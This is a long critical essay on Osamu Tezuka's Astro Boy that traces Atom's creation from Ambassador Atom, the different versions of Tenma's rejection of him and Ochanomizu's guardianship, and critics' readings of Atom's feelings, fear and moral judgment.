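# Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy: How Tetsuwan Atom Was Created and What Kind of Mind He Has

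## From Ambassador Atom to Tetsuwan Atom, 1951–1952

*Tetsuwan Atom* ("Iron-Armed Atom"; *Astro Boy* in English) is a Japanese comic by Osamu Tezuka about a robot boy, Atom. It ran from April 1952 to March 1968 in Kōbunsha's monthly boys' magazine *Shōnen*, and in 1963 it became Japan's first animated television series. The English name dates from that year's American broadcasts. Atom has a metal body, 100,000 horsepower and an electronic brain. In the story, a scientist, Dr. Tenma, builds him in the likeness of his dead son, Tobio, and later sells him to a circus. Atom then lives among humans, attends school with their children and fights for them, though they do not always treat him as one of their own.

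Atom first appeared as a supporting character in *Ambassador Atom* (*Atomu Taishi*), a serial that ran in *Shōnen* from April 1951 to March 1952. The story is stranger than the series that grew out of it, and Atom already has a mind of his own.

### Tezuka and the models for Atom

Tezuka (1928–1989) grew up in Takarazuka, a small town with a famous all-female musical theatre, and his father showed Chaplin and Disney films at home. Tanaka (2010), in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, describes how the teenage Tezuka worked in an army arsenal in Osaka and survived an air raid on top of its watchtower, when a bomb struck the roof two metres below him. In July 1945 he entered a wartime medical course at Osaka Imperial University. He finished it in 1951 and chose comics over medicine, though he went back for a doctorate ten years later. By 1951 he had completed several long science fiction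 comics, including *Metropolis* (1949). The manga critic Natsume (2022) points out in *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy* that Tezuka was 23 when *Tetsuwan Atom* began. Tezuka was only just moving his work from Osaka to Tokyo at the time.

Tezuka modeled Atom on two earlier robots. One was the artificial child in *Metropolis*, who is drawn as a girl and can fly. The other was Perry (or Perii), a jet-propelled robot with the same 100,000 horsepower that Atom would have. Perry came from *Putchar in Wonderland*, a 1947 comic by another artist, Fukujirō Yokoi, about a boy from the year 2947 who travels to the Moon and Mars. The online comics encyclopedia Lambiek also lists Perry as an inspiration for Atom. Yokoi died of tuberculosis in 1948, before Atom appeared. Tezuka based the points of Atom's hair on his own hair, which stood on end in the morning.

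It is harder to say how much Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) influenced Atom. Akihiro Yamamoto, in a chapter on Atom and nuclear energy in Jawinski and Richter (2024), *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan*, treats the film as the source of Atom's setting and quotes Tezuka's admiring remarks on its crowd scenes. But according to SF Encyclopedia's *Tezuka Osamu* entry, Tezuka had not seen the film when he drew his own *Metropolis* and was working from an illustrated article about it. His admiring remarks could easily come from a later viewing, so they don't settle the matter. If the encyclopedia is right, Lang's film contributed mostly some pictures and a premise to Atom.

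### The name and the nuclear engine

Tezuka later recalled that he had first planned a story called *Atom Continent*, about an imaginary country that used nuclear energy peacefully. He wrote that the idea came to him as he remembered a hydrogen bomb test on Christmas Island in the Pacific. The editors of *Shōnen* thought a continent was too large, and with the deadline close, the title was quickly changed to *Ambassador Atom*.

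The memory cannot be right as it stands. Yamamoto points out that Britain's hydrogen bomb tests at Christmas Island began in 1957, and that even the first American test in the Pacific came in November 1952, eight months after the last instalment of *Ambassador Atom*. In 1951 Tezuka could have read only speculation. Japanese newspapers were following the race between the United States and the Soviet Union to build the bomb, and Yamamoto reproduces a front-page story from the *Asahi Shimbun* of 22 March 1951 about whether a coming test at Eniwetok Atoll might be of a hydrogen bomb. That article probably appeared too late to influence the title, which a magazine dated April would have needed earlier, but it shows what newspapers were reporting at the time.

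Another comic that Tezuka published in 1951, *The Future World*, better supports the gist of what he remembered. In Tanaka's description of the plot, two hostile powers have tested nuclear weapons for so many years that the radiation has produced a new and cleverer species. Tezuka was plainly thinking about nuclear tests that year, but he seems to have connected the memory to the wrong test. The name Atom was also less of an invention than his story suggests, since Yamamoto knows of earlier characters called Atom in Japanese comics and children's books from the Occupation (1945–1952).

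Tanaka notes that the first story, *Ambassador Atom*, never suggests that Atom runs on nuclear energy. Yamamoto credits the critic Minato Kawamura with tracing the first explicit statement that he does to the April 1956 issue of *Shōnen*, four years into *Tetsuwan Atom*, where Atom has a "super-small nuclear engine". Natsume, who had always assumed that Atom used atomic fuel, was startled to find a panel from a 1954 story in which Atom's mother fills him up with oil.

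Tezuka had explored the idea before 1956. In *The Red Cat*, a *Tetsuwan Atom* story of 1953, Professor Ochanomizu, the scientist who looks after Atom, repairs him and accidentally raises his power output. Atom glows and sets fire to whatever he holds. Ochanomizu compares his body to an atomic bomb and warns that anyone who touches it will die of radiation. For some years, then, the stories did not describe an engine that would explain Atom's name or the radiation in this episode.

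### The plot of *Ambassador Atom*

Most of the original artwork for the serial has disappeared, and Tezuka redrew it. Woodrow Phoenix, reviewing the fifteenth volume of the English edition, identifies the story printed there as the redrawn version. The fullest plot summary is on the fan-written Astro Boy Wiki's *Ambassador Atom* page. According to that page, the republished story gave Atom his familiar hair and boots but otherwise left him unchanged. Some small details of the story may still date from after 1951.

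The story opens in a Tokyo theatre, where showmen have picked up a boy in the street to fight a robot, Atom, on stage. Just before the match, the boy shouts that his father is in the audience and runs to him. The showmen send a big robot after him, but the child it brings backstage bursts into tears and says he only came to watch the show. Atom points out that this is a different boy. The first boy has gone home with the wrong father, and he puzzles the family by asking why they aren't going back to the Japanese ship. The next morning, the couple's real son turns up on the doorstep.

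Ochanomizu comes to the school to examine the two boys. He brings a photograph of a flying saucer and an enlargement showing his own face at one of the windows. The lost boy recognises the saucer as his home. A party goes into the mountains, finds the ship and watches it open, and each of them meets his own double.

The doubles, who have bigger ears, come from a second Earth that was a copy of this one, down to its separate countries. That Earth blew up, but they escaped in rockets and have been wandering through space for thousands of years. American and French ships have landed too, and all three countries promise to take the refugees in.

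Then famine hits the Earth, and humans start to hunt the newcomers they had welcomed. Tenma's double, who also lost a son called Tobio but never built a robot to replace him, asks to meet Atom. The attention he gives Atom makes Tenma furiously jealous, so Tenma gets the secret police to arrest him on a charge of plotting to take over the Earth. Tenma then kills him with a liquid that shrinks living things to specks of dust and leaves their clothes empty, and he plans to do the same to all the space people. When Atom finds out and rebukes him, Tenma destroys Atom with a gun.

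The secret police spray the liquid from what are more or less water pistols, killing a great many of the space people, including Ochanomizu's double. When Ochanomizu and a schoolteacher, Mr. Mustachio, protest to Tenma, he jails them. The surviving space people declare war and drop atomic bombs, which wreck the jail. Both men survive and find Atom's body in the ruins. Ochanomizu repairs him and sends him to the space people's ship to ask for peace.

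Atom proposes that half of the humans and half of the space people move to a neighbouring planet such as Mars or Venus, and that the rest share the Earth. The space people think this is fair. Atom leaves his head with them as a pledge that he will do his best to persuade the humans to agree.

On Earth he makes no progress at first. Tenma insists that there must never be a treaty, and the police side with him. Atom, headless, replies that their logic is twisted and that he has no choice but to fight them. He smashes up the building and runs after them. Some of Tenma's men start to wonder whether they were wrong. Tenma calls them traitors and aims the liquid at them, but they shoot first and he turns to dust himself. Before the emigrants' rocket takes off, the leader of the space people returns Atom's head, along with a second, adult face.

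Summaries of the story give different causes for the killing. The Astro Boy Wiki cites jealousy and Tanaka cites a food shortage, and neither mentions the other cause. The two are compatible, because jealousy explains why Tenma organised the massacre and hunger would explain why other people went along with it.

### What Atom can already do

Atom's first act in the story is to tell the truth on behalf of a crying child. His second important act is to tell his maker, Tenma, that Tenma is doing wrong, and he loses his body as a result. Tenma did not build loyalty to himself into Atom. Nobody has asked Atom to confront him, and the space people are not Atom's kind. He has nothing to gain from their survival except perhaps the affection of one man, who is already dead.

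The peace mission requires more of him. Ochanomizu sends him, but Atom proposes the terms, which call for the same sacrifice from both peoples. According to Tanaka, the job falls to a robot because Atom, who was made by a human, is the only one on Earth without a double on the ships. He therefore belongs to neither side and can mediate between them. This explains why he might be impartial, but not why the space people should trust a machine built by the man who is exterminating them. Presumably Atom leaves his head with them as a pledge to earn that trust. A pledge only makes sense from someone who can commit himself to a future action and who minds losing what he has left behind. By accepting it, the space people treat Atom as a party to the agreement rather than a messenger, who would not need to leave a pledge.

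He keeps his promise to try persuasion, but when it fails, he attacks the people he was sent to persuade. Some of them then reconsider, at least as much because they fear what is happening as because of his argument.

In this story the headless Atom talks, argues and remembers what he promised, even though his thinking takes place in his head, at least in the later series. Tezuka does not seem to have worried here about where a robot's mind was.

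A robot of this kind was new in Japan. Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy*, compares Atom with the robots of pre-war popular fiction, many of them by Jūza Unno, a science fiction writer Tezuka read. Unno's Annette (1937) is as intelligent as a human, but she is an organism made of artificial tissue. His Mister F. (1939) is a machine that looks like a living Japanese boy and takes the boy's place to carry out secret operations for a Russian scientist. He has no personality, and when he isn't under enemy control he is broken and runs wild. The closest to Atom is Princess Olga (1940–41), a mechanical assistant with vacuum tubes and an "electric brain" who is brilliant at her work but cannot make a friend.

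Outside comedy and fairy tales, then, pre-war robots were either machines or had something like a human mind, but hardly ever both. Atom is a machine that makes its own moral judgments. Ito attributes the change partly to Japanese and foreign influences and partly to the mood of the Occupation years, when people expected science to achieve almost anything and atomic energy symbolized its promise. Computers can't have had much influence, because hardly anyone in Japan had heard of them.

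### The editor's request

Accounts differ on how readers received *Ambassador Atom*. The Astro Boy Wiki calls it a large success. Scrmbl's *Astro Boy is the key to everything*, a popular article that is unreliable on some dates, calls it something of a failure and far too complicated for children. The complicated plot may lend the second view some support. Neither source gives figures, but both say boys loved the robot.

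According to Tezuka's memoir *Boku wa Mangaka* ("I Am a Manga Artist"), shortly before the serial finished, the chief editor of *Shōnen* (Takeshi Kanai, according to Scrmbl) suggested a new series with Atom as the hero, because readers liked him best. Tezuka hesitated, saying that Atom was a robot. The editor agreed, but he wanted a robot of flesh and blood whom children could feel close to, one "that cries, laughs and gets angry for justice", and not one whose head and arms came off easily.

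That last condition is odd, because Atom had just made peace between two worlds by taking his head off. The Atom of the first serial could already judge, make promises and get angry. The condition suggests that the editor thought a hero also needed to cry and laugh, and to have a body that readers could forget was a machine.

Tezuka wrote the conversation down years later, and he also remembered a hydrogen bomb test from before any had taken place, so the wording is surely a reconstruction. The outline is easier to believe, because the new series began in the very next issue and its hero was an emotional robot. Tezuka also says that he and the editor had in mind the precedent of Fuku-chan, a little boy who started as a side character in a comic by Ryūichi Yokoyama and became popular enough to get his own series.

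The magazine's advance notice gave the title as *Tetsujin Atom*, "Iron Man Atom". *Tetsujin* sounded heavy, and by the April 1952 issue it had become *Tetsuwan*, "Iron-Armed".

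## A replacement for a dead son: Tenma, the circus and Ochanomizu

When *Ambassador Atom* opens, Atom is already performing on a stage in Tokyo because his maker stopped wanting him. Tezuka told this backstory several times over more than twenty years. He kept the outline much the same but changed Tenma's state of mind and how Ochanomizu gets hold of Atom.

### From Tobio to Atom

Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident. ComicsAlliance's *The Real Astro Boy Story*, a jokey but detailed article, describes several pages of the boy driving, then a large panel of the car exploding and his legs flying out. Tenma uses all the Ministry's knowledge and power to make a robot that looks exactly like Tobio. The date is 7 April 2003, half a century in the future for Tezuka's first readers. Tenma loves the robot like his real son, and it goes by Tobio's name.

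This lasts until Tenma notices that the robot does not grow. Yamada, in *Tokiwa-sō to Ikebukuro no manga bunka* ("Tokiwa-sō and the Manga Culture of Ikebukuro"), a lecture on Tezuka and his younger colleagues, quotes the comic's narrator, who calls this a "terrible flaw" and fondly refers to the robot as "Tobi-chan". In the Japanese, Tenma comes to hate this fact rather than the robot itself, but the robot suffers for it. Tenma beats him with a broom, according to ComicsAlliance, and sells him to a circus owner called Ham Egg.

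His size is not the only thing that sets the robot apart from a human boy. In one set of panels Atom prefers cubes, with their mechanical shapes, to flowers. The obvious reading is that he has no human sense of beauty. But he isn't indifferent. He likes one thing better than another, which is a taste of some kind, even if it isn't the one Tenma hoped for. (Plenty of human children would also rather have the blocks.)

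The circus that bought him names him Atom, the first name of his own after a dead boy's. His work there is mainly destroying other robots. Ham Egg won't let him wear clothes, because he is a robot, and won't pay for safety equipment either. ComicsAlliance describes how Atom's friend Tornado burns up while jumping through high-voltage beams in front of the crowd. Ochanomizu eventually gets Atom out and becomes his guardian.

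### How the versions differ

Yamamoto, writing in Jawinski and Richter, finds that in the 1951–52 serial Tenma gives up the artificial boy only because the boy cannot grow up. The later plot complicates this, because Tenma is jealous of his double's interest in Atom even though he has no use for the robot as a son. He seems to regard Atom as his own long after selling him.

In the Astro Boy Wiki's account of that serial, Ochanomizu acquires Atom by repairing him rather than by rescuing him from a circus, and Tenma's death leaves nobody to dispute the arrangement. In the more familiar account, Ochanomizu takes over the Ministry and a new law on robot rights frees Atom. That version is hard to fit into this plot, because Tenma commands the secret police until they kill him. The collected edition treats the serial as separate from the continuity of *Tetsuwan Atom*, in which Tenma is alive. ComicsAlliance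 describes him in the later stories as too ashamed of what he did ever to be reconciled with Atom.

The 1963 television series keeps Tenma's motive, but according to SF Encyclopedia's *Astro Boy* entry, grief has driven him mad before he orders the Ministry's scientists to build the robot. Beethoven's Fifth plays as he brings it to life. Years later, upset that the robot has not grown, he berates Atom for being only a machine and sells him. The Ministry eventually forces Tenma to retire, and the robot rights law allows his successor, Ochanomizu, to rescue Atom. Atom is traumatised by Tenma's words and distressed that he has no mother, so Ochanomizu builds him robot parents and later a sister, Uran.

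Tezuka retold the origin story in a newspaper serial that ran from 1967 to 1969, and this version is the harshest. Slings & Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 7*, a review of the English edition, calls much of the added detail "surprisingly harrowing". Tenma now has a wife, who acts as a mother to Atom and tries to protect him, but Tenma sells him in a drunken rage. ComicsAlliance reads the drinking as Tezuka's attempt to excuse Tenma. That may be right, but the wife weakens that excuse. She had lost the same son and wanted to keep the robot, so grief cannot have left Tenma with no other choice.

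In June 1975 Tezuka drew a new, short version, *The Birth of Astro Boy*, to open a series of reprints. Brienza, reviewing the English edition in *Astro Boy 1&2*, found it a perfunctory recap for people who already know the story. But it reverses the television version on one point. According to Comics Review's *Osamu Tezuka's Original Astro Boy volumes 1 & 2* (2016), Tenma is content with the robot for a while, and as his mind *recovers* he sees that this unchanging thing is not Tobio. He sells it because it has become an insult to his real boy. If that paraphrase is fair to the comic, the Tenma of 1975 is easier to understand than the drunkard of the newspaper serial, because he acts partly out of loyalty to his son, but harder to forgive, because he is sober and sane.

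Ochanomizu's position is also different in the 1975 version. He is an independent researcher who happens to see Atom perform at the robot circus, realizes he is unlike any robot he knows, and persuades the owners to part with him. In the television version, a law frees Atom before a guardian takes him in, whereas in 1975 he passes from one adult to another by private agreement, and in Comics Review's summary nobody asks him what he wants.

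### What Tenma's argument proves

Madness, drink and returning sanity all lead Tenma to the circus, and in each case the same piece of reasoning lies underneath. Written out, it comes to something like this:

1. Tenma wanted Tobio back.
2. Tobio was a child, and a child grows.
3. Atom cannot grow.
4. So Atom is not Tobio.

The conclusion is true, but it was already true on the day Tenma switched the robot on, because Tobio was dead and Atom was somebody else with his face. Growth has little to do with it. Suppose the Ministry had moved Atom into a slightly larger body every spring, which the people who built him could probably have done. The third premise would then be false, and Atom would still not be Tobio. He would only have been a more convincing likeness for longer. Atom's failure to grow stopped Tenma from pretending that the robot was his son.

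So the argument shows that Atom fails as a replacement, and that no replacement was possible. It doesn't justify selling him to the circus. For that, Tenma must also assume that he owed the robot care only if the robot was Tobio. Nothing in the story supports this assumption, and it looks wrong for ordinary families. Some parents who lose a child have another in the hope of getting the first one back. They are bound to be disappointed, but nobody thinks this entitles them to sell the second child.

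Tenma could answer that a second child is human and Atom is only a machine, as he tells Atom in the television series. That is a separate argument from the first, which was about Atom not being the dead son. If people owe nothing to a machine, Tenma could have sold the robot on the first morning, whether or not it was going to grow, because he had ordered it himself and knew what it was. The same series also shows Atom suffering from the remark, which is some evidence against it.

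There is a better case for Tenma than the one he makes. Nobody can love on command, and it must have been dreadful to sit at breakfast with a face that still looked exactly as Tobio's had on the day he died. Perhaps Tenma could fairly say that he couldn't go on, but then he owed Atom a decent home somewhere else. He had made a being with the feelings and needs of a small boy and raised it to think of him as its father, and it is hard to see how his disappointment could cancel that obligation. He could have looked for someone like Ochanomizu, but he sold Atom to Ham Egg instead.

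The 2009 Hollywood-style film starts from nearly the same facts but ends differently. According to SF Encyclopedia, the son dies in one of his father's experiments, and the father builds the robot, rejects it and finally accepts it. Although the robot hasn't become the dead boy by then, the father no longer requires it to.

### Ochanomizu as guardian

Ochanomizu never had a son for Atom to replace, and his care doesn't depend on Atom resembling anyone. He places Atom in a family and sends him to school. In the television series, he builds the parents because Atom misses having a mother. Tenma's love, by contrast, depended on a condition that Atom could never have met.

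It holds up less well when one looks at who decides what Atom will become. Professor Latinx, a comics site at the University of Texas, describes Ochanomizu taking charge of the boy's upbringing after recognising his "potential". Atom is extensively engineered in this period, learning to fly and gaining many of the powers he will use to protect the weak. These may be gifts, but they also make him extremely useful to Ochanomizu, who heads a ministry and goes on to send him into danger repeatedly. In the 1975 version, Ochanomizu asks for Atom rather than the circus's ordinary robots because Atom is unlike the other acts.

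Yamada quotes an exchange that is hard to reconcile with Ochanomizu's image as a kindly professor. Ochanomizu tells Atom that his body contains only the workings needed to serve humans. Atom begs for at least a heart that can find things beautiful, and Ochanomizu flatly refuses. His claim about Atom's purpose is strange, because Tenma built Atom to be his son, not to serve humans. Ochanomizu has given Atom a new purpose and talks as if it had been there from the start.

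The cubes and flowers also change how the request reads. Atom once had a preference of his own, but he has now accepted that it doesn't count and that a human would have to install the proper kind of taste in him. Tenma rejected him for not being human enough, and here Ochanomizu declines to make him more human.

Ochanomizu is still a better guardian than Tenma. He refuses Atom one thing but goes on looking after him, and a guardian may have reasons for saying no. Parents also decide a great deal for their children, but children grow up and eventually make those decisions themselves. Atom doesn't grow, which is what Tenma hated about him, so he may never reach that age and may always need a guardian.

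### Tenma and Victor Frankenstein

Critics have seen Tenma as more than a bad father. Yamamoto compares him with Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, who creates a living being alone, without a woman, and runs away in disgust as soon as it moves. The abandoned creature learns from Victor's notebooks how it was made and kills members of his family. It begs him for a female companion. Victor agrees, but destroys her when she is almost finished, and more deaths follow.

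For Yamamoto, Atom is likewise a "cursed child", born from a scientist's sense of loss. He is interested in how people in both stories pursue a goal too intently and cause a catastrophe that nobody planned. He adds that in the twentieth century, scientific projects became too large for one person. The state supplied the money and the workforce, and each department pursued its own target, as happened with nuclear energy. Tenma fits this description better than Victor does, because he had a ministry behind him and Victor worked alone.

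Yamamoto's subject is nuclear power, however, so the comparison emphasizes science out of control. Atom is not out of control, and in the first serial he tries to stop Tenma's killing spree. The makers' motives also differ, since Victor wanted to discover the principle of life and found the result hideous at first sight, while Tenma wanted one particular boy and was happy with the robot until it failed to change. The stories are most alike in that both makers abandon their creations, but Ochanomizu matters more here than Yamamoto allows, because Atom gets parents and a sister, while Shelley's creature asks for company and never gets it.

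Tezuka himself had the comparison in mind, but he cast a different robot as the monster. In *Frankenstein*, a *Tetsuwan Atom* story of 1952–53 that Yamamoto also discusses, a robot called Frankenstein malfunctions and wrecks the factory where it works. A villain then gets hold of it and uses it for crimes. Tezuka based its appearance on the 1931 film, drawing it as a square-headed giant in black. Atom, who is at most half its size, defeats it and turns it into a good robot.

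### Ōtsuka and the body that cannot grow

The critic Eiji Ōtsuka put the flaw at the centre of his book *Atomu no meidai* ("The Astro Boy Problem", 2003), which Yamamoto considers by far the most influential discussion of the series. An unsigned essay, *The Astro Boy Problem and Immaturity*, quotes and explains the book's main argument, which is first of all about drawing. Tezuka learned from Disney to build characters out of simple signs, or "codes". Such a body has no real flesh, so Mickey Mouse can be crushed in one scene and whole again in the next. Tezuka gave characters drawn this way hearts, which made them able to suffer and die.

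His early comics use science to bring this about. In *Chiteikoku no kaijin* ("The Mysterious Underground Men", 1948), scientists give a rabbit called Mimio intelligence and an upright walk. Humans taunt him that he is still only a rabbit, and he dies after doing all he can for them. Yamada quotes Fujiko F. Fujio, who read the comic when he was young and later became a famous comics artist, recalling that the death astonished him and that he hadn't known a children's comic could do that.

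But a body made of signs cannot grow up, and Ōtsuka argues that Tezuka made this limit of his art part of Atom's story. Atom has a heart like a human's, but his manufactured body will always be the same. Tenma throws him out because he does not grow, which is true of every character Tezuka drew.

Yamada, who follows Ōtsuka here, asks why not growing should be a "terrible flaw" in a robot, when no robot grows. Yamada's answer is that Tezuka was mocking his own medium and felt uneasy about moving readers to tears with such simple drawings. The plot offers a simpler explanation, that Tenma was expecting a son. A boys' magazine also had good commercial reasons to keep its hero the same age. But neither explanation rules out Ōtsuka's reading. Most comics heroes stay young for decades without anyone in the story noticing, whereas Tezuka had a character notice and made it the cause of everything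 that follows.

The other half of Ōtsuka's reading concerns Japan. At the end of *Ambassador Atom*, the space people give Atom an adult face with the message "Let us meet again as adults." While the serial was running, Japan signed its peace treaty with the Allies and a security treaty with the United States. General Douglas MacArthur, who had run the Occupation, had compared the maturity of Japan's democracy to that of a twelve-year-old boy. *The Astro Boy Problem and Immaturity* concludes that the serial is an allegory of the peace between Japan and America, with Atom as the boy whom the other side expects to grow up.

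The dates support only part of this. MacArthur made his remark in May 1951, a month after the serial began, and the treaties followed in September. Both could have shaped the ending, but not the first idea of the robot boy. Because Tezuka redrew the serial, the exact wording of the message may not date from the Occupation. The comparison is also imperfect. Japan was a party to its treaties, whereas Atom belongs to neither side, and hunted refugees are an odd way to portray an occupying army.

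The adult face is relevant to Tenma, whatever its connection to MacArthur. Tenma measured growth by height, and Atom would never get taller. The space people had seen Atom keep a promise that required some sacrifice, and they expected him to become an adult. They also showed that a robot's face can be changed, though Atom still has the boy's face in *Tetsuwan Atom*.

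## What Atom can feel and how he judges right and wrong

In the comics, Atom thinks with an electronic brain and feels with a heart (*kokoro*, the Japanese word for the seat of feeling and will). His body never grows, but Ochanomizu can add kinds of feeling to his heart or refuse to. Atom also has a special power to tell whether a person is good or bad. Tezuka was not careful about how the brain, heart and power fit together, and the stories are inconsistent.

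### The electronic brain and the heart

Atom's brain resembles the computers of the early 1950s. Natsume remarks on the vacuum tubes inside him, which seem odd beside an atomic engine. Computers of that time used these glass valves as switches, and a real computer with enough of them filled a room. People commonly called such a computer an "electronic brain" because they associated it with calculation and memory, and they did not expect it to feel sadness.

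Tezuka gave robots feelings before he created Atom. Sun Minqiao's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Kingendai Nihon no taishū bunka ni okeru "robotto" no hyōgen kenkyū* ("A Study of How Robots Are Depicted in Modern Japanese Popular Culture"), describes an unpublished comic that Tezuka drew around 1945, while he was working in the arsenal. In it, a robot labourer called Pupo asks the heroes to smash him and his five hundred comrades, because he would rather die at once than be worked until he breaks. Another robot, Princess Cobra, sides with the heroes against her maker until he presses a button on her dress that takes away her will. Atom has no such button, so when he defies Tenma in *Ambassador Atom*, Tenma has to shoot him.

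Tezuka Productions, the company that manages Tezuka's work, describes Atom's heart as "more human than the human heart". This is hard to reconcile with the stories in which he lacks ordinary human feelings and asks for them. The company's summary of the 2003 television series describes him as the world's first robot with a heart, which some people admire and others want to destroy. He is less unusual in the comics, where other robots have feelings too. *Robots, Cyborgs & Androids in the Manga of Osamu Tezuka* (Brophy, 2003) lists a scene from *The Blue Knight* (1965) in which another robot mourns his murdered wife and son.

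Atom grieves too, and Brophy cites how he mourns the robot Electro in 1955 and Pluto and several other robots in 1964. He also laughs and loses his temper, as the editor of *Shōnen* had wanted. Natsume finds Atom's moods unpredictable and his sense of justice almost tiresomely strong.

In these stories, Atom has some feelings and lacks others, and he can tell which. A sceptic could object that Tenma only built a machine that sheds tears at the right moments, and the drawings of Atom's insides can't settle the question. But Atom also says that there are feelings he lacks. A machine built only to imitate emotion would have no reason to say this, since it could act out fear as easily as grief.

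### The fearful heart

Tezuka based the plot of "Coral Reef Adventures", which appeared in a summer supplement to *Shōnen* in July 1954, on this difference. That March, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had dropped fallout on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and its crew of 23, although the boat was outside the official danger zone. Yamamoto, in his chapter in Jawinski and Richter, infers from the date that Tezuka drew the story immediately afterwards.

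Atom asks Ochanomizu for a fearful heart so that he can be like a human for two days. Then the captain of a fishing boat comes to him for help. Six months earlier, near the equator, the boat passed a ship that turned out to be highly radioactive, and the crew have been falling ill ever since. Atom finds this "Ghost Ship" and goes aboard, though he is frightened. It is full of horses, rabbits, guinea pigs and other animals. The bomb testers had put them there to study the effects of radiation, then let the ship drift.

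The animals give Atom a note telling him to save the animals meant for the next tests, with the test schedule and the position of the ship that will carry them. Atom refuses to do anything so frightening. Just then the two days run out and his robot heart comes back. He rescues the animals shortly before the test and tells Ochanomizu, "I don't need such a thing as a fearful heart."

Fear doesn't always stop Atom from acting. He was afraid when he boarded the Ghost Ship, but he went aboard anyway. With the other ship, he refuses to go when he has his fear and goes when he doesn't, although the facts are the same, so fear seems to explain the difference. But the danger was also greater, because the Ghost Ship was an unknown risk, whereas the other ship was going to be under a hydrogen bomb on a known date. His fear grew with the danger, as fear should. His refusal wasn't silly either, since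 he got the animals away with very little time to spare.

Atom is also no longer afraid when he decides that fear is useless. He can remember both conditions, so he is better placed to compare them than any human. But an hour earlier, when he was still afraid, he would have given a different answer, and he would have had the bomb more vividly in mind. He seems to be judging by the success of the rescue.

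The critic Minato Kawamura, whom Yamamoto quotes, thinks Atom draws the wrong lesson. Writing in 2011, the year of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Kawamura argued that Atom, as a "child of science", had a duty to be "rightly afraid of what science had created". He thought people should confront such a fear rather than try to overcome or neutralise it. Yamamoto finds this view understandable after Fukushima.

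The story's ending counts against Kawamura, because a timer neutralises Atom's fear and the animals live. The beginning supports him more, because whoever left a radioactive ship drifting through fishing grounds should have been a little more afraid. In Yamamoto's summary, Atom rescues one shipload of animals but does nothing about the bomb tests, which someone still afraid of the bomb might have questioned.

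But the people running the tests had been able to feel fear all their lives, and that hadn't protected the animals. Kawamura is more convincing about Tezuka's readers, who could not fly out to sea and had good reason to be frightened, than about Atom, who can know that a bomb would destroy him and take care without feeling afraid. Without fear, though, Atom can't be brave in the ordinary sense, as he was when he boarded the Ghost Ship in spite of his fear. The rescue did more good, but it can't have taken the same courage.

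### The heart that Ochanomizu refused

Ochanomizu lent Atom fear but refused to give him a sense of beauty. Yamada quotes the refusal without naming the story, so it is unclear which request came first. The order matters a little because, if the refusal came after "Coral Reef Adventures", Ochanomizu could have pointed out that Atom's last new heart had nearly led to the deaths of a shipload of animals.

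Ochanomizu's stated reason for refusing Atom a sense of beauty, that Atom is built only to serve humans, would have been a stronger reason to refuse him the fearful heart. Fear made Atom refuse to rescue someone, while a sense of beauty would at worst have delayed him. Perhaps Ochanomizu objected less to fear because Atom would have it for only two days. Or he may have seen that someone who enjoys flowers can spend time on something that benefits nobody else.

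Atom humbly asks for "at least" this one heart, as if he had already given up on the others. To want it, he must know that other people find things beautiful and believe that he is missing something worthwhile. He didn't choose his taste for cubes, but here he wishes for a different taste, and people usually form such wishes only after they have thought about what sort of person they would like to be.

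The two requests are also a problem for Sun's general account of Atom. Sun calls him a "proxy", a type that includes later Japanese robots such as the cat Doraemon. A proxy has a will of its own and acts independently, but to fulfil humans' wishes rather than its own. This fits most of Atom's missions well enough, but it doesn't fit the requests, because nobody except Atom wanted him to be afraid or to admire flowers.

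### The power to tell good people from bad

The usual list of Atom's seven powers includes the ability to tell good people from bad, which sounds like a conscience, alongside jet-powered flight, searchlight eyes and a machine gun in his behind.

Atom's power to pick out bad people is much less than a conscience. A gangster with a detector that did the same thing without error could use it to choose his accomplices. Knowing who is wicked doesn't include any wish to stop them, so Atom's wish to stop them must come from somewhere else.

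A detector of this sort also judges people, whereas a conscience mostly has to judge actions. In *Ambassador Atom*, Tenma's men take part in a massacre, and some later wonder whether they were wrong. Those doubts would have made any earlier reading out of date, and the detector wouldn't have told Atom whether to argue with the men or knock the building down.

Sun's summary of that serial contains a better test. Ken'ichi, its boy hero, asks Atom to destroy the people from the spaceships, and Atom refuses. Sun describes Ken'ichi as simple and innocent, a boy whom Tenma's plot has turned against his own double, a former friend. Atom could refuse a wicked order from a good boy only by judging the order itself. Sun also notes that Atom tries to talk Tenma out of the killings before using force, which an ability to detect villains would not explain.

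Sun worries that with someone so strong and so reliably right among them, the humans no longer have to tell good from evil, do their own fighting or answer for a war, and can stay as immature as they like. This is partly true, since most of the humans in *Ambassador Atom* follow whoever spoke last. But Atom doesn't do all their judging for them. He proposes peace terms that both peoples have to accept, and it is Tenma's own men who finally turn on him.

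### "Electro" and the missing evil heart

The best-known objection to Atom's mind is that he is not perfect, because he has no evil heart. Readers commonly attribute this remark to Skunk Kusai, a gang leader in "Electro", which was published as a booklet with the January 1955 issue of *Shōnen*. The story is about an invisible robot that Skunk gets hold of. Tezuka modelled Skunk on the American actor Richard Widmark and, according to the Astro Boy Wiki, specifically on the killer Widmark played in *Kiss of Death* (1947).

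Skunk argues that a complete mind can choose evil, and that Atom's mind is incomplete because he can't. The conclusion follows from these premises, and it would also make Skunk more complete than Atom.

If a "complete" mind means one just like a human's, Skunk has shown only that Atom is not human, which Atom already knew. If it means a mind with everything it ought to have, Skunk must explain why anyone ought to have an evil heart. An ability to do evil is easier to defend than a taste for it. A woman who finds a wallet in the street is able to keep it, and her honesty in returning it would mean less if she weren't. But if she is never tempted to keep it, nobody would say that part of her mind is missing. Skunk's argument works only if an "evil heart" is the ability to do evil, but he seems to mean a taste for it.

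Atom may be able to choose evil. He disobeys Tenma and Ken'ichi, so he doesn't simply follow orders. That doesn't prove he could choose evil, because he disobeys in order to do right, as a robot with an unbreakable rule to do right would. "Coral Reef Adventures" is stronger evidence against Skunk's view. With the fearful heart in place, Atom knows that the animals will die and is strong enough to save them, but he refuses. The danger may excuse him. If it doesn't, fear was enough to make him do wrong.

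Evil doesn't come from a special part in Tezuka's other robots either. Mitchi, the artificial child in *Metropolis* who was one of the models for Atom, at first only wants to find a mother and father. In Sun's summary, Mitchi leads an uprising to destroy human society after a villain reveals that Mitchi is a robot and has no parents. The hatred seems to come from the same heart as the longing for parents. Mitchi would be more complete than Atom by Skunk's standard, though most readers would probably also consider Mitchi unhappier.

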